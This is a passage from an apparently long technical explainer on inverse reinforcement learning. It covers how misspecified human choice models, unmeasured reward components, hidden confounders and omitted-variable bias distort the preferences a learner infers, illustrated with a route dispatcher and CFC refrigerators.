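What people say is more accessible. If the dispatcher complains about the monthly bill, the complaint is good evidence for the weight of 3. To use it, the learner must assume that the complaint reflects the dispatcher's wishes better than the choices do. That assumption seems reasonable for one known bias, but extending it to human values in general would take a great deal of work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) describes how Shah and colleagues tried to learn the choice model and the reward function from data in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

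### Wrong models that predict well

A choice model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches how the person really chooses. Steinhardt and Evans give an example involving procrastination. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task that reduces their reward by 1 unit, and the learner tries to infer how much they value finishing it. Waiting slightly reduces the benefit, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but this person waits until the last day.

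After six days of delay, a learner that assumes noisy but otherwise optimal choices assigns a very high probability to the hypothesis that the result isn't worth the work to the person. When the person finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give immediate drawbacks and benefits extra weight), never assigns a high probability to that hypothesis. Both learners receive the same nine days of data, and the difference between their conclusions comes entirely from their choice models.

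In this example, the person's last-minute effort at least gives the first learner evidence that something is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case with almost no such evidence, in which a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring work will predict 99 per cent of the days correctly. The true explanation would predict all of them, but with a small error in how the learner models planning, it could get more than one day wrong, and the false explanation would then fit better.

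Judging a learner on its predictions does not favor the right reward function over a wrong one that predicts as well. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that a closer look at how the person works would reveal the goal, but they note that language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted words better than models built around it.

The learner can make similar errors if it misjudges what a person could do or what they knew. If it believes an action was available when it wasn't, it may infer that the person strongly values avoiding that action. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the learner assumes they knew it was closed, it might infer that they wanted a walk.

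### When a small error is enough

Skalse argues that nobody will produce a perfect model of human choice, since building one would mean answering many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. So it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models tolerate. It first requires only that the learned reward function have the same optimal policies as the true one. Under this requirement, a learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors. In the Boltzmann model, an action's probability rises exponentially with its value to someone who acts optimally afterwards. This model tolerates any departure in which the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often.

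The half-noticed toll fails this test because, with a weight of 3, the free road is better in the first choice, but the dispatcher takes the toll road on 73 per cent of nights. If the learned reward function must also rank every policy correctly, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are robust only to an error in the noise level.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate at first presumed that a small error in either would still give similar results, but two years later *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that nothing guarantees this. The paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are almost unrelated. If the reward function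 can take any form, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the recovered and true reward functions.

For the discount factor, the reason is potential shaping. In the riverside example, the bonus could be 450 and the penalty 500, which cancel at a discount factor of 0.9 because the penalty discounts to 450. If the true factor is 0.91, the penalty discounts to 455 and each visit loses 5. A system that planned with the true factor would then avoid the river for no reason. Multiplying both numbers by 100 would raise the loss to 500 without changing the learner's predictions, because the two would still cancel at 0.9.

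Transition probabilities allow a similar trick. Suppose the learner believes that a road jams on 10 per cent of nights. A reward of 900 for a jam and −100 for a clear run then averages zero. If the road really jams on 11 per cent of nights, the average is 10, and the jams make the road attractive.

These are worst cases, and few learners would choose such odd reward functions. Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rules favour small rewards, and a learner with weights only on minutes and tolls couldn't represent a bonus for the river. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions might avoid these results. They add that this is safe only if the allowed functions include the true one, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what it is.

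Their 2024 paper also covers small errors in the observed policy. In any choice model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, some opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. A dispatcher with weights of 0.01 and 0.015 pays in the first choice on 50.25 per cent of nights. Reversing both weights gives 49.75 per cent, so an error of half a percentage point could reverse the preferences the learner infers. This would hardly matter if the dispatcher were nearly indifferent, but the same figures could come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically.

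### Conditions for a better guarantee

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can construct a demonstrator who differs very slightly from the assumed model but leads the learner to a badly wrong reward function. This demonstrator's bias falls on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

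Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the error. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̃ the learned ones, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the demonstrator's real choice probabilities are from those the model would predict under the true weights. Then, on average over possible datasets:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

The constant c is a lower limit on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. If the bound holds, the limit on the squared error shrinks in proportion to D as the model improves. Hong and colleagues also bound D by a multiple of the error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities the demonstrator believes in.

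The bounds can be loose. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula guarantees only that D is below about 9. For comparison, overlooking half of the toll in the first choice gives a D of about 1.

The disagreement with Skalse and Abate comes mainly from the assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits best, which excludes the shaping terms behind the river example. They also assume that c is above zero, so the fit must worsen whichever way the weights move from that best set. They measure error by the difference between weights. Skalse and Abate object to this measure because doubling every weight would count as a large error even though it changes no decision. The theorem from Hong and colleagues also averages over datasets for one true set of weights, but Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers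 every possible reward function.

Hong and colleagues state the assumption about c for each state and action separately, which makes it stronger than it looks. Neither toll choice can separate the two weights by itself, so c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. A version that averaged over both choices could cover this case. Hong and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough.

In all their experiments, the learner infers a single number. In three small grid worlds, this was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad. For this game they also pooled the play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to how these people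 really played, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign of sudden failure. This is encouraging for learners with few features, but the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit were unlikely to arise with only one number to infer.

So a better model of human choice should improve the recovered weights when there are few of them and the choices vary enough to separate them. It may not help a learner with a separate reward for every state. In both cases D is hard to check, because calculating it requires the true weights. The learner that gives tolls a weight of 1.5 predicts the half-attentive dispatcher's choices perfectly, so we couldn't tell from the fit that D is large.

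### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that only had to predict or imitate people could reproduce their mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why this isn't enough for a plan in which a system observes a user, infers the user's preferences and then tries to improve the world according to them. In the "easy" version of the problem, the system has unlimited computing power and complete data about the user's behaviour.

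Even then, the most accurate model of the user would only reproduce what the user does. To find a better policy, the system needs a model of error to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. If a planner treats the dispatcher's failure to account for tolls as a mistake, it will avoid roads that the dispatcher takes, but if it treats that failure as a preference, it will take those roads more often. The choice model therefore matters most when a machine uses IRL to pursue people's objectives more capably than they can, which is also the use of IRL that promises the most.

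There may be no true weights for the learner to recover, although all of this assumes there are. People do not have a reward function written down in the brain, and describing a person as having one is an interpretation. It requires deciding which situations to observe, what to do when someone says one thing and does another, and how to extend their preferences to circumstances they have never faced. Different decisions can give different weights, and there may be no further fact about the person that makes one set correct. The dispatcher, for example, might value a euro at a minute and a half on the road and at three minutes when the bill arrives, and feel equally sure both times.

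These difficulties could mean either that no good description exists or that a good one is hard to find. If none exists, learning what people want becomes harder, because even with a perfect choice model, there would be no definite weights to recover. The learner could still report a range of weights. For a toll of 2 euros, a road that saves more than six minutes is worth taking whether a euro is worth one and a half minutes or three, and one that saves less than three minutes is not worth taking in either case. Between three and six minutes, the decision depends on which of the dispatcher's two judgements should count.

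## Five ways a component can go unmeasured

A component is unmeasured when the data cannot show its weight, which can happen for five reasons. If the logs contain only minutes and tolls, a learner could not infer how much the dispatcher minds noise, even with a perfect model of how the dispatcher chooses. Adding a column for noise would help only if the routes open to the dispatcher differed in noise, since otherwise the column would hold the same number on every line.

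| Why the data cannot show the weight | Example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The raw data contain the component, but no feature stands for it | The logs list every street and the city publishes the number of homes on each, but the learner uses only minutes and tolls | A feature computed from the data already there |
| The demonstrator saw it, but nobody recorded it | Residents phone the dispatcher to complain, and nobody logs the calls | Records of the calls, or an interview with the dispatcher |
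| It never varied | All the company's vans have the same engine, so the dispatcher never chose between a loud van and a quiet one | Choices between vans that differ |
| The demonstrator did not know about it or could not affect it | Households bought refrigerators cooled with CFC gases before anyone knew that these harmed the ozone layer | Choices or statements by people who know about it and can do something |
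| It always moved together with another component | Wherever tolls are higher, fewer people live beside the road, in exact proportion | Choices on roads where the two come apart |

The reasons can overlap. Noise might be both unrecorded and tied to tolls, and then recording it would still not reveal its weight.

### Gaps in the features and gaps in the choices

A missing feature is the easiest gap to repair, because the information is already available, and it often causes a mismatch between the model's predictions and the observed choices. With the right weights on minutes and tolls but none on noise, the exponential choice model predicts that the dispatcher will take the back streets on half of all nights. The true figure is 4 per cent, far too low to be chance. But the mismatch can disappear if the learner can adjust the other weights. In this example, the learner could match the dispatcher's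 percentages exactly by inferring that the dispatcher enjoys long trips and tolls.

Whether the raw data contain something can be a matter of degree. Steinhardt and Evans consider a video of two pilots flying a plane. A slight push on the controls or a nod to a colleague may matter a great deal, but the footage is not labelled with states and actions, so someone must first build a system that identifies them. If an attacker strikes one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, that system has to classify his response either as an action that reveals what he values or as something that merely happened. A ready-made classifier would do this before the learner fitted any weights.

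When a component never varies between the options, its weight cancels out of every comparison, as the weight on net height did for routes to the same customer. A thousand more nights of data from the same vans would not help estimate such a weight, but a few weeks with some electric vans in the fleet might.

The learner can infer more from an option that the dispatcher had and always refused. Suppose the vans could have cut through a hospital's grounds on each of 100 nights and never did. That record would be unlikely if the chance of their taking the short cut were above about 3 per cent a night. Under the exponential model, with one unit of reward worth ten minutes, the short cut must then be at least 35 minutes worse than the usual road. The logs set no upper limit. The true figure could be 40 minutes or the equivalent of several years, so if a planner found a way to save an hour by driving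 past the wards, the logs would not show whether the dispatcher would approve.

When components always change together, the learner can recover only their combined effect, as with the toll roads that always cost one euro for every two minutes saved. Suppose each extra euro of toll spares exactly three homes from noise. If the dispatcher treats a euro as equivalent to two minutes lost and sparing three homes as equivalent to one and a half minutes gained, the dispatcher will act as if a euro of toll were equivalent to only half a minute lost. A single toll road lined with houses would separate the two weights if it were offered often enough. Components are rarely exactly proportional in practice, but a strong correlation has a similar effect in a short record because the components vary separately on only a few nights.

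### What the demonstrator did not know

For decades, households bought refrigerators cooled with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974, two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Suppose a learner has a record of every refrigerator sold in 1955, including its price, size, running costs and refrigerant. Some models used ammonia, so harm to the ozone layer varies between purchases, and the learner has a feature for it.

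This learner would estimate a weight on ozone close to zero, with a small margin of error. That estimate would correctly predict what people bought in 1955, but it would almost certainly be wrong about what they wanted, since few of them would have been indifferent to skin cancer. There would be none of the usual warnings, such as a poor fit, a feature that never changes or a wide range of weights that fit equally well.

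This is the same error as with the person who walked to a closed café. Steinhardt and Evans also mention someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A learner that modelled the beliefs of buyers in 1955 would avoid wrongly inferring that they gave ozone zero weight, but it would treat their purchases as no evidence about ozone, so the weight would remain unknown.

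Knowledge alone might not have been enough to reveal the weight. A buyer in 1980 who had read about the ozone layer could still have chosen a CFC model, reasoning that one refrigerator makes no noticeable difference to the atmosphere. Decisions with more influence would provide better evidence, such as support for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty in which governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The learner would have to assume those 1955 buyers would have felt the same way, had they known, to apply that evidence to them.

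### Why a richer description does not measure everything

A designer could avoid choosing features by giving every street its own reward, or by training a neural network to learn features from detailed maps. Nobody would then have to list the components in advance and risk leaving one out.

This solves part of the problem. Let φ(s) be the measured features of a state and ψ(s) an unmeasured component with weight v. The true reward is then:

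R(s) = w·φ(s) + vψ(s)

A learner with a free parameter for every state can fit R(s) as a whole, including the unmeasured part. Before rounding, the percentages for the dispatcher's three routes imply that the motorway is 3 minutes better than the ring road and 27 minutes better than the back streets. These are the differences in full cost, even though the data include nothing about noise. Where choices have later consequences, potential shaping leaves some further ambiguity, but the learner can still broadly recover the total value of the places the dispatcher visits.

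The learner cannot divide that total into weights. Suppose it knew the correct weights on minutes and tolls. Those alone would make the back streets 8 minutes better than the motorway, but they are 27 minutes worse, which leaves 35 minutes to explain. The true reason is 70 extra homes at half a minute each. But 14 speed bumps at two and a half minutes each would produce the same total, and so would one stretch of road where drivers fear theft.

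The choice between these explanations matters when the learner has to value a street the dispatcher never used. A smooth street lined with houses is a bad route if the reason is noise, but a good one if the reason is speed bumps. A list of street values has no entry for the new street. A neural network would produce a value for it, but many functions give the same values to the streets in the logs and different values to the new one, so the result depends on which function training happened to find. Values for familiar streets can also become wrong. If the reason is noise and developers replace the houses on the back streets with warehouses, a penalty attached to those streets would remain even though the reason for it is gone.

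An observer who could see how good each outcome was might still be unable to predict choices in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows how well each works on its current patients. The observer sees the treatments, the patients' blood pressure and the results. In these data, the first treatment succeeds with 40 per cent of patients and the second with 60 per cent. All the patients then start taking another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of them had before.

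Bellot and colleagues give two accounts of the disease that fit the earlier data perfectly. Under one, the second treatment now succeeds with 80 per cent of patients and the first with 20 per cent. Under the other, the first succeeds with 80 per cent and the second with 40 per cent. The observer does not know which account the AI relies on, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, and this is more likely when the new condition was already common in the data.

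Recording more variables can supply a missing feature or an observation that nobody had logged. It doesn't help with a component that never varied, that always moved with another, or that the demonstrator did not know about or could not affect. Those gaps come from the choices people made, so a more detailed record of the same choices would still have them. Very large datasets can also be systematically incomplete. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an internet company might have a record of someone reading course notes online nearly every day, but is less likely to have a record of the exam they later took or the internship it led to. A learner with only the online record could wrongly infer that the person valued reading the notes for its own sake.

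### When the demonstrator saw more than the learner

An unrecorded observation can do more harm than a hidden weight. If a resident phones to say that a baby has fallen asleep, the best route changes without any change to the log. A separate reward for each street cannot represent this, because the street's value now depends on something outside the recorded state. A hidden variable that affects both a choice and its result is called a hidden confounder, and it can mislead a learner about what its own actions would achieve.

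*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) works through an example based on drone footage of motorway traffic. A driver either accelerates (X = 1) or holds back (X = 0). Half the time, the car in front is braking. The driver sees its tail light and accelerates exactly when the car is not braking, but the footage does not show the light. The distance between the cars is good (Y = 1) if the driver accelerates behind a car that is not braking or holds back behind one that is. Otherwise it is bad (Y = 0). The reward is αY, where α is positive but unknown.

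This driver always chooses correctly and so earns α every time. In the footage, a good distance follows whenever the driver accelerates, and also whenever the driver holds back:

E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y | X = 1] = 1

A standard IRL method treats these averages as the effects of the two actions. It therefore estimates that every policy earns α, as much as the driver does, and might output the policy of always accelerating. But the car in front is braking half the time, so this policy earns only 0.5α.

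The learner's reward function had the right form, with α correctly taken to be positive. The error was in the predicted consequences of actions, and more footage would only repeat the misleading pattern. Without the tail light, any policy would be right half of the time, so the learner could not have earned more than 0.5α, but it could not have discovered this from the footage. In another version of the example, the distance depends only on the driver's own action, and the driver mistakenly holds back 10 per cent of the time. The same method then learns to always accelerate and earns α, compared with the driver's 0.9α.

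Causal methods can sometimes get around a hidden confounder. They start from a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence others and where hidden variables act. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that an imitator can match the demonstrator's performance, whatever the reward function, if every action meets one of two conditions. Either the recorded variables the imitator uses block every path that links the action to the outcome through a common cause, or the action no longer affects the outcome once the imitator chooses its later actions. In the driving example, the front car's braking links the driver's action to the distance, and no recorded variable lies on that path. If the driver had instead reacted to the front car's change of speed, which a drone can film, the learner could block the path by taking that speed into account.

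For IRL, the imitator must also drop any inputs it doesn't need for blocking these paths. It can then calculate the effects of its own policy from the recorded data. Bareinboim and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two actions and several hidden variables. Standard imitation and standard IRL did worse than the demonstrator, while causal imitation matched it. Causal IRL consistently outperformed the demonstrator by using the extra knowledge that two of the outcome features raised the reward.

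The tail light is a severe case. In another test, Bareinboim and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four causal diagrams and measured the gap between the imitators' performance and the demonstrator's. Ordinary imitation had an average gap of at most 0.27 per cent, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 per cent for the causal version in the three diagrams where it applied. Hidden confounders did little damage in most of these models, though real situations may not resemble random models.

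Extra data can even make matters worse. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a four-legged robot crossing a maze in a wind that no one records. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the robot's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns to rely on it and then steers into walls when the wind changes. Across a set of such tasks, methods that used every recorded variable almost never succeeded, while two new causal methods that left out misleading variables like the compass achieved about 90 per cent of the demonstrator's success rate on average. The researchers needed the causal diagram to know that the compass should be left out.

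The mix of hidden circumstances may also change between the demonstrations and later use. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can see these circumstances when it acts, but not in the demonstrations. At one of the two extremes they find, the hidden circumstances affect how the world changes but not the reward. Roadworks that the dispatcher knew about but did not log might be an example. The learner can then safely imitate, because any policy that reproduces the demonstrator's overall frequencies of states and actions is optimal, provided that the demonstrations covered all the circumstances that arise later.

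If the circumstances affect only the reward, the demonstrations may be useless for imitation. Suppose that each night the residents of either East Street or West Street are asleep, and that the vans used East Street on 70 per cent of nights. The dispatcher may have always avoided the sleeping residents, or may have always sent the vans past them. The logs would be the same in both cases, and a learner that inferred the wrong explanation would wake people every night. Noise is one of these harder cases, because it changes how good a street is without changing where the van ends up.

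Some variables missing from the data are also unknown to the demonstrator. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline tickets. Pricing staff know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, and an imitator should try to respond to them as the staff do. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff do not know them when they set the profit margin, so the imitator should treat the resulting price changes as noise.

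To separate the two, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the price, averages zero and is unrelated to its own value a known number of steps earlier. Older records then help predict the present situation but are unrelated to the present noise, so the learner can use them to work out what the staff intended. This gives the best imitation that the recorded history allows, but Shao and colleagues note that the staff's private information remains unidentifiable. An imitator might therefore price tickets well without anyone learning how much weight the staff gave to a festival or a holiday.

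### Estimating how much is missing

Even if nobody can recover an unrecorded observation, it would help to know how much its absence matters. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate this in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with an example in which doctors correctly give treatment A to the 25 per cent of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL might infer that B has the higher reward and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. A planner using that reward would give every patient B, which is wrong for a quarter of them.

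The data fit equally well with near-perfect doctors and a missing variable. The better explanation depends on whether one has more trust in the doctors or in the data collection. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts and ask how much hidden information would make their decisions look optimal. For each episode n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, they add an adjustment to the shared reward r(x,a) for taking action a in recorded state x:

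r(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙₖₐ

The function κ is a bell-shaped function of x centred at μₖ. The number zₙₖₐ raises or lowers the reward for action a near that centre, but only in episode n. The estimate of how much is missing is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers, averaged over episodes. The form of the adjustment has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the method could shrink every z and multiply its effect to compensate, and the total would no longer measure how much is missing.

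The method first sets every z to zero and fits the shared reward by ordinary IRL. It then freezes that reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty that keeps them small. Freezing the shared reward ensures that the adjustments account only for what the recorded data left unexplained.

Benac and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a simulated agent moves to the middle of a square and then turns left or right according to a hidden bit, a yes-or-no fact set at the start. The learner sees only the agent's position. Two longer versions add a second turn, which depends on the same bit in one version and on an independent bit in the other. The second setting is a simulator of brain cancer with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The researchers removed variables from the simulator step by step. They generated 500 demonstrations for each of these tasks.

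The third setting uses real records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither. The table shows how often each model matched the demonstrator's action. The navigation figures cover only the areas where paths divide, because both models matched more than 99 per cent of actions elsewhere.

| Task and what the learner saw | Ordinary IRL (%) | With adjustments (%) | Size of adjustments |
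|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one turn, one hidden bit | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation: two turns, one hidden bit | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two turns, two hidden bits | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all variables except one tissue measure | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two tissue measures and time | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
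| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the adjustments grow with the number of hidden bits, not the number of turns. They also grow as the cancer simulator hides more variables. In the intensive care data, adding variables that provide little information about treatment hardly changes the size of the adjustments, but adding all the recorded variables cuts it by more than half. The adjustments also show where the learner lacks information. When the learner sees only time in the cancer simulator, the adjustments are large around months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL does badly.

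The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence that the method works than the comparison of sizes within each setting. In the intensive care test, the method used 30 centres and four possible actions, which gives 120 adjustable numbers for each stay, but an average stay contains only about 60 recorded decisions. The penalty keeps most of the numbers small, but with so many available, a close match to past decisions is not surprising. The match also would not help with a new patient, because nobody would know that patient's adjustments in advance.

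Benac and colleagues say that they estimate how much information may be missing but do not recover it. In the navigation tasks, the adjustments sort the trips into two or four groups that match the hidden bits, but they don't show what the bits stand for. A hospital that found a large adjustment would know that its records probably lack something important, and roughly where, but would have to ask its doctors what it was. The estimate also depends on the doctors being right. If they had given treatment A to a random quarter of patients by mistake, the dataset could look the same, and the method would report the same amount of missing information.

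The method can detect a gap only if the missing information changed what the demonstrators did. It finds no unexplained choices when the vans all have identical engines, or when noise always falls as tolls rise. For the refrigerators sold in 1955, the ozone adjustment would be zero because no buyer's choice depended on ozone.

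## What a missing component does to the learned objective

A missing component can also distort the weights on the measured components. Suppose we look only at nights when the first dispatcher, who minds noise, chooses between two roads with the same toll. This dispatcher considers disturbing one home as bad as a half-minute delay, so a unit of noise, defined as six homes disturbed, is as bad as a three-minute delay. If each minute saved adds 1 to the reward, each unit of noise subtracts 3. In this city the faster road always passes more houses, and each minute saved adds 0.2 units of noise.

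A road that saves 5 minutes then brings 1 unit of noise, which makes it better than the slow road by 5 − 3 = 2. Under the exponential choice model, that difference is a log-odds of 2, so the dispatcher takes the road on 88 per cent of nights. A learner whose logs contain only minutes attributes the whole difference to the 5 minutes saved and infers a weight of 2/5 = 0.4 per minute. A road that saves 10 minutes is better by 10 − 6 = 4, which gives the same weight, 4/10 = 0.4. This weight predicts the correct choice probability for every road in the logs, so more nights on the same roads would only make the learner more certain of it.

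Now suppose a planner that uses this weight finds a new road that saves 10 minutes but brings 5 units of noise.

| Road | Minutes saved | Units of noise | True value | Value at 0.4 per minute | Value at 1 per minute, ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the logs | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| In the logs | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| New | 10 | 5 | −5 | 4 | 10 |

The planner gives the new road a score of +4, although its true value is −5. It would predict that the dispatcher takes this road on 98 per cent of nights, when the real figure is below 1 per cent.

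The weight of 0.4 is the correct value of a minute saved together with the noise that usually comes with it. Raising the weight to 1, the value of the minute alone, and changing nothing else would make the learner's scores worse on every road in the table. At 0.4 per minute, the error in a road's score is 3 × (noise − 0.2 × minutes saved), which is the missing weight times the amount by which the road's noise exceeds the usual level. For the new road, this is 3 × (5 − 2) = 9, the whole difference between +4 and −5. The learned weight can also make scores too low. With silent electric vans, a minute saved would be worth the full 1, and a planner that counted it as 0.4 would do too little to save time.

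### The omitted-variable formula

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, sets out how it works in models of a choice between two options. Let x₁ be the difference between the options in the measured component and x₂ the difference in the missing one, with true weights β₁ and β₂. Suppose that x₂ partly follows x₁:

x₂ = c + d·x₁ + u

Here d is the amount of the missing component that comes with each unit of the measured one, and u is the part of x₂ that varies independently. An analysis that leaves out x₂ then estimates approximately:

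b₁ = (β₁ + β₂d) × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² var(u)))

The number 3.29 is the variance that the choice model assumes for all the influences it doesn't include. The bracket shifts the weight on the measured component, and the square root shrinks it. In the dispatcher's logs, noise follows minutes exactly, so u is zero, the square root has no effect, and the learned weight is 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If noise also varied independently of minutes, with a standard deviation of half a unit, the learned weight would fall further, to about 0.31.

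The formula also applies to maximum-entropy IRL, which gives the same choice probabilities as the economists' model. Rawat and Rust write that "features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about", so most applications are likely to have some bias of this kind.

The bias can be large enough to reverse a preference. If each minute saved brought half a unit of noise, the bracket would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the dispatcher would seem to prefer slow roads. With several measured features, each one absorbs part of the missing weight. This is why the learner could match the dispatcher's percentages on the three original routes by inferring a preference for long trips and tolls. Among those routes, each extra minute goes with 10 fewer homes disturbed if tolls stay the same. Ten homes are worth 5 minutes, so after subtracting the extra minute, the learner infers a gain of 4 minutes. Each extra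 euro goes with about 18 fewer homes, worth about 9 minutes, which turns a loss of 2 minutes into an apparent gain of about 7.

A researcher who suspects an omission can use the formula in reverse to bound the true weight. Suppose each unit of noise lowers the reward by at most 5, and each minute saved adds at most 0.3 units of noise. Ignoring any shrinkage, a learned weight of 0.4 on minutes saved then implies a true weight between 0.4 and 0.4 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.9. Benac and colleagues point out that econometricians have long used similar analyses to judge how robust an estimate is to an omitted variable. But the researcher must get the limits from outside the logs, and must already have thought of noise as a possible omission.

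### When the weights only shrink

If the missing component is independent of everything measured, d is zero and only the shrinkage remains. The shrinkage occurs because a dispatcher who avoids a fast road when it is loud looks erratic to a learner that cannot observe noise. The choice model measures reward in units of this apparent inconsistency, so every weight becomes smaller as the dispatcher seems more erratic.

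*Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) measured this effect in simulated choices that depended equally on two independent variables and on chance. With both variables in the analysis, the estimate of a weight whose true value was 1 averaged 1.000. Without the other variable, it averaged 0.664, slightly below the 0.70 that the formula predicts. Five other distributions for the missing variable gave averages between 0.61 and 0.70. In Mood's simulations, the shrinkage grew with the missing variable's weight, from 5 per cent when that weight was half the measured variable's to 39 per cent when it was twice as large.

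All the measured weights shrink by about the same factor, so their relative sizes stay about the same. A euro would still be worth two minutes to the dispatcher. Cramer also found that the average effect of the measured variable on the probability of a choice hardly changed, because smaller weights move the predicted probabilities towards the middle of their range, where each unit of reward has more effect.

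Shrinkage, like the unknown scale of the weights, matters little to a planner that serves one person, but it can mislead in other uses. Mood warns against comparing weights between groups, because the analysis may leave out more for one group than for another. Two dispatchers who value time equally would get different weights if noise varied more from road to road in one city than in the other. A similar problem arises if an engineer adds a hand-written term to a learned reward. If the weight on a minute has shrunk from 1 to 0.66, a penalty of 5 for using a certain bridge, meant to equal five minutes, will count as about seven and a half.

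The missing component may be independent of the others in the logged options but not in new ones. If the new fast roads are louder than the old ones, a planner with the right ratio between minutes and euros will still choose roads that the dispatcher would reject for their noise.

### Measuring what the learner cannot see

The omitted-variable formula gives the error for a particular set of choices. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a more general result, which limits how much worse than the demonstrator a learner can do when its features miss part of the true reward. The paper assumes that the true reward is w\*·φ(s), with the weight vector w\* scaled to length one. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A is called the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A selects some of the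 features.

The kernel of A contains every change in the features that the learner cannot detect. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the greatest effect on the true reward that such a change of length one can have:

ρ = max w\*·v, over all v in the kernel of A with length at most 1

The teaching risk equals the length of the projection of w\* onto the kernel, which contains the changes in features that the learner cannot detect. For example, suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the learner sees only the first feature. The kernel then consists of vectors of the form (0, t), and the projection of the weights onto it is (0, 0.6), so the teaching risk is 0.6. If the learner saw only the second feature, the risk would be 0.8.

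The risk depends on more than the number of hidden features. A single sensor that measured 0.8 times the first feature plus 0.6 times the second would bring the risk to zero, because it would measure the reward itself. The risk also depends on units. The dispatcher's weights of 1 on minutes and −3 on noise give a risk of about 0.95, but counting noise in single homes would change the weights to 1 and −0.5 and the risk to about 0.45. The dispatcher's preferences would be the same, so a teaching risk means little without some idea of how far the hidden features can vary.

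### Risk multiplied by reach

Suppose the learner's feature expectations exactly match the demonstrator's in every feature the learner sees. Any remaining difference between their full feature expectations lies in the kernel of A, where only the hidden part of the weights affects the reward. The true values of their policies therefore differ by at most ρ times the norm of that difference.

Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to imperfect imitation. If the visible feature expectations differ by less than ε, then:

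gap in true value < ε/σ(A) + ρ × diam μ(Π)

σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change that the learner can detect. If a sensor barely responds to something, a small mismatch in its readings can correspond to a large real one. The last factor, diam μ(Π), is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two available policies.

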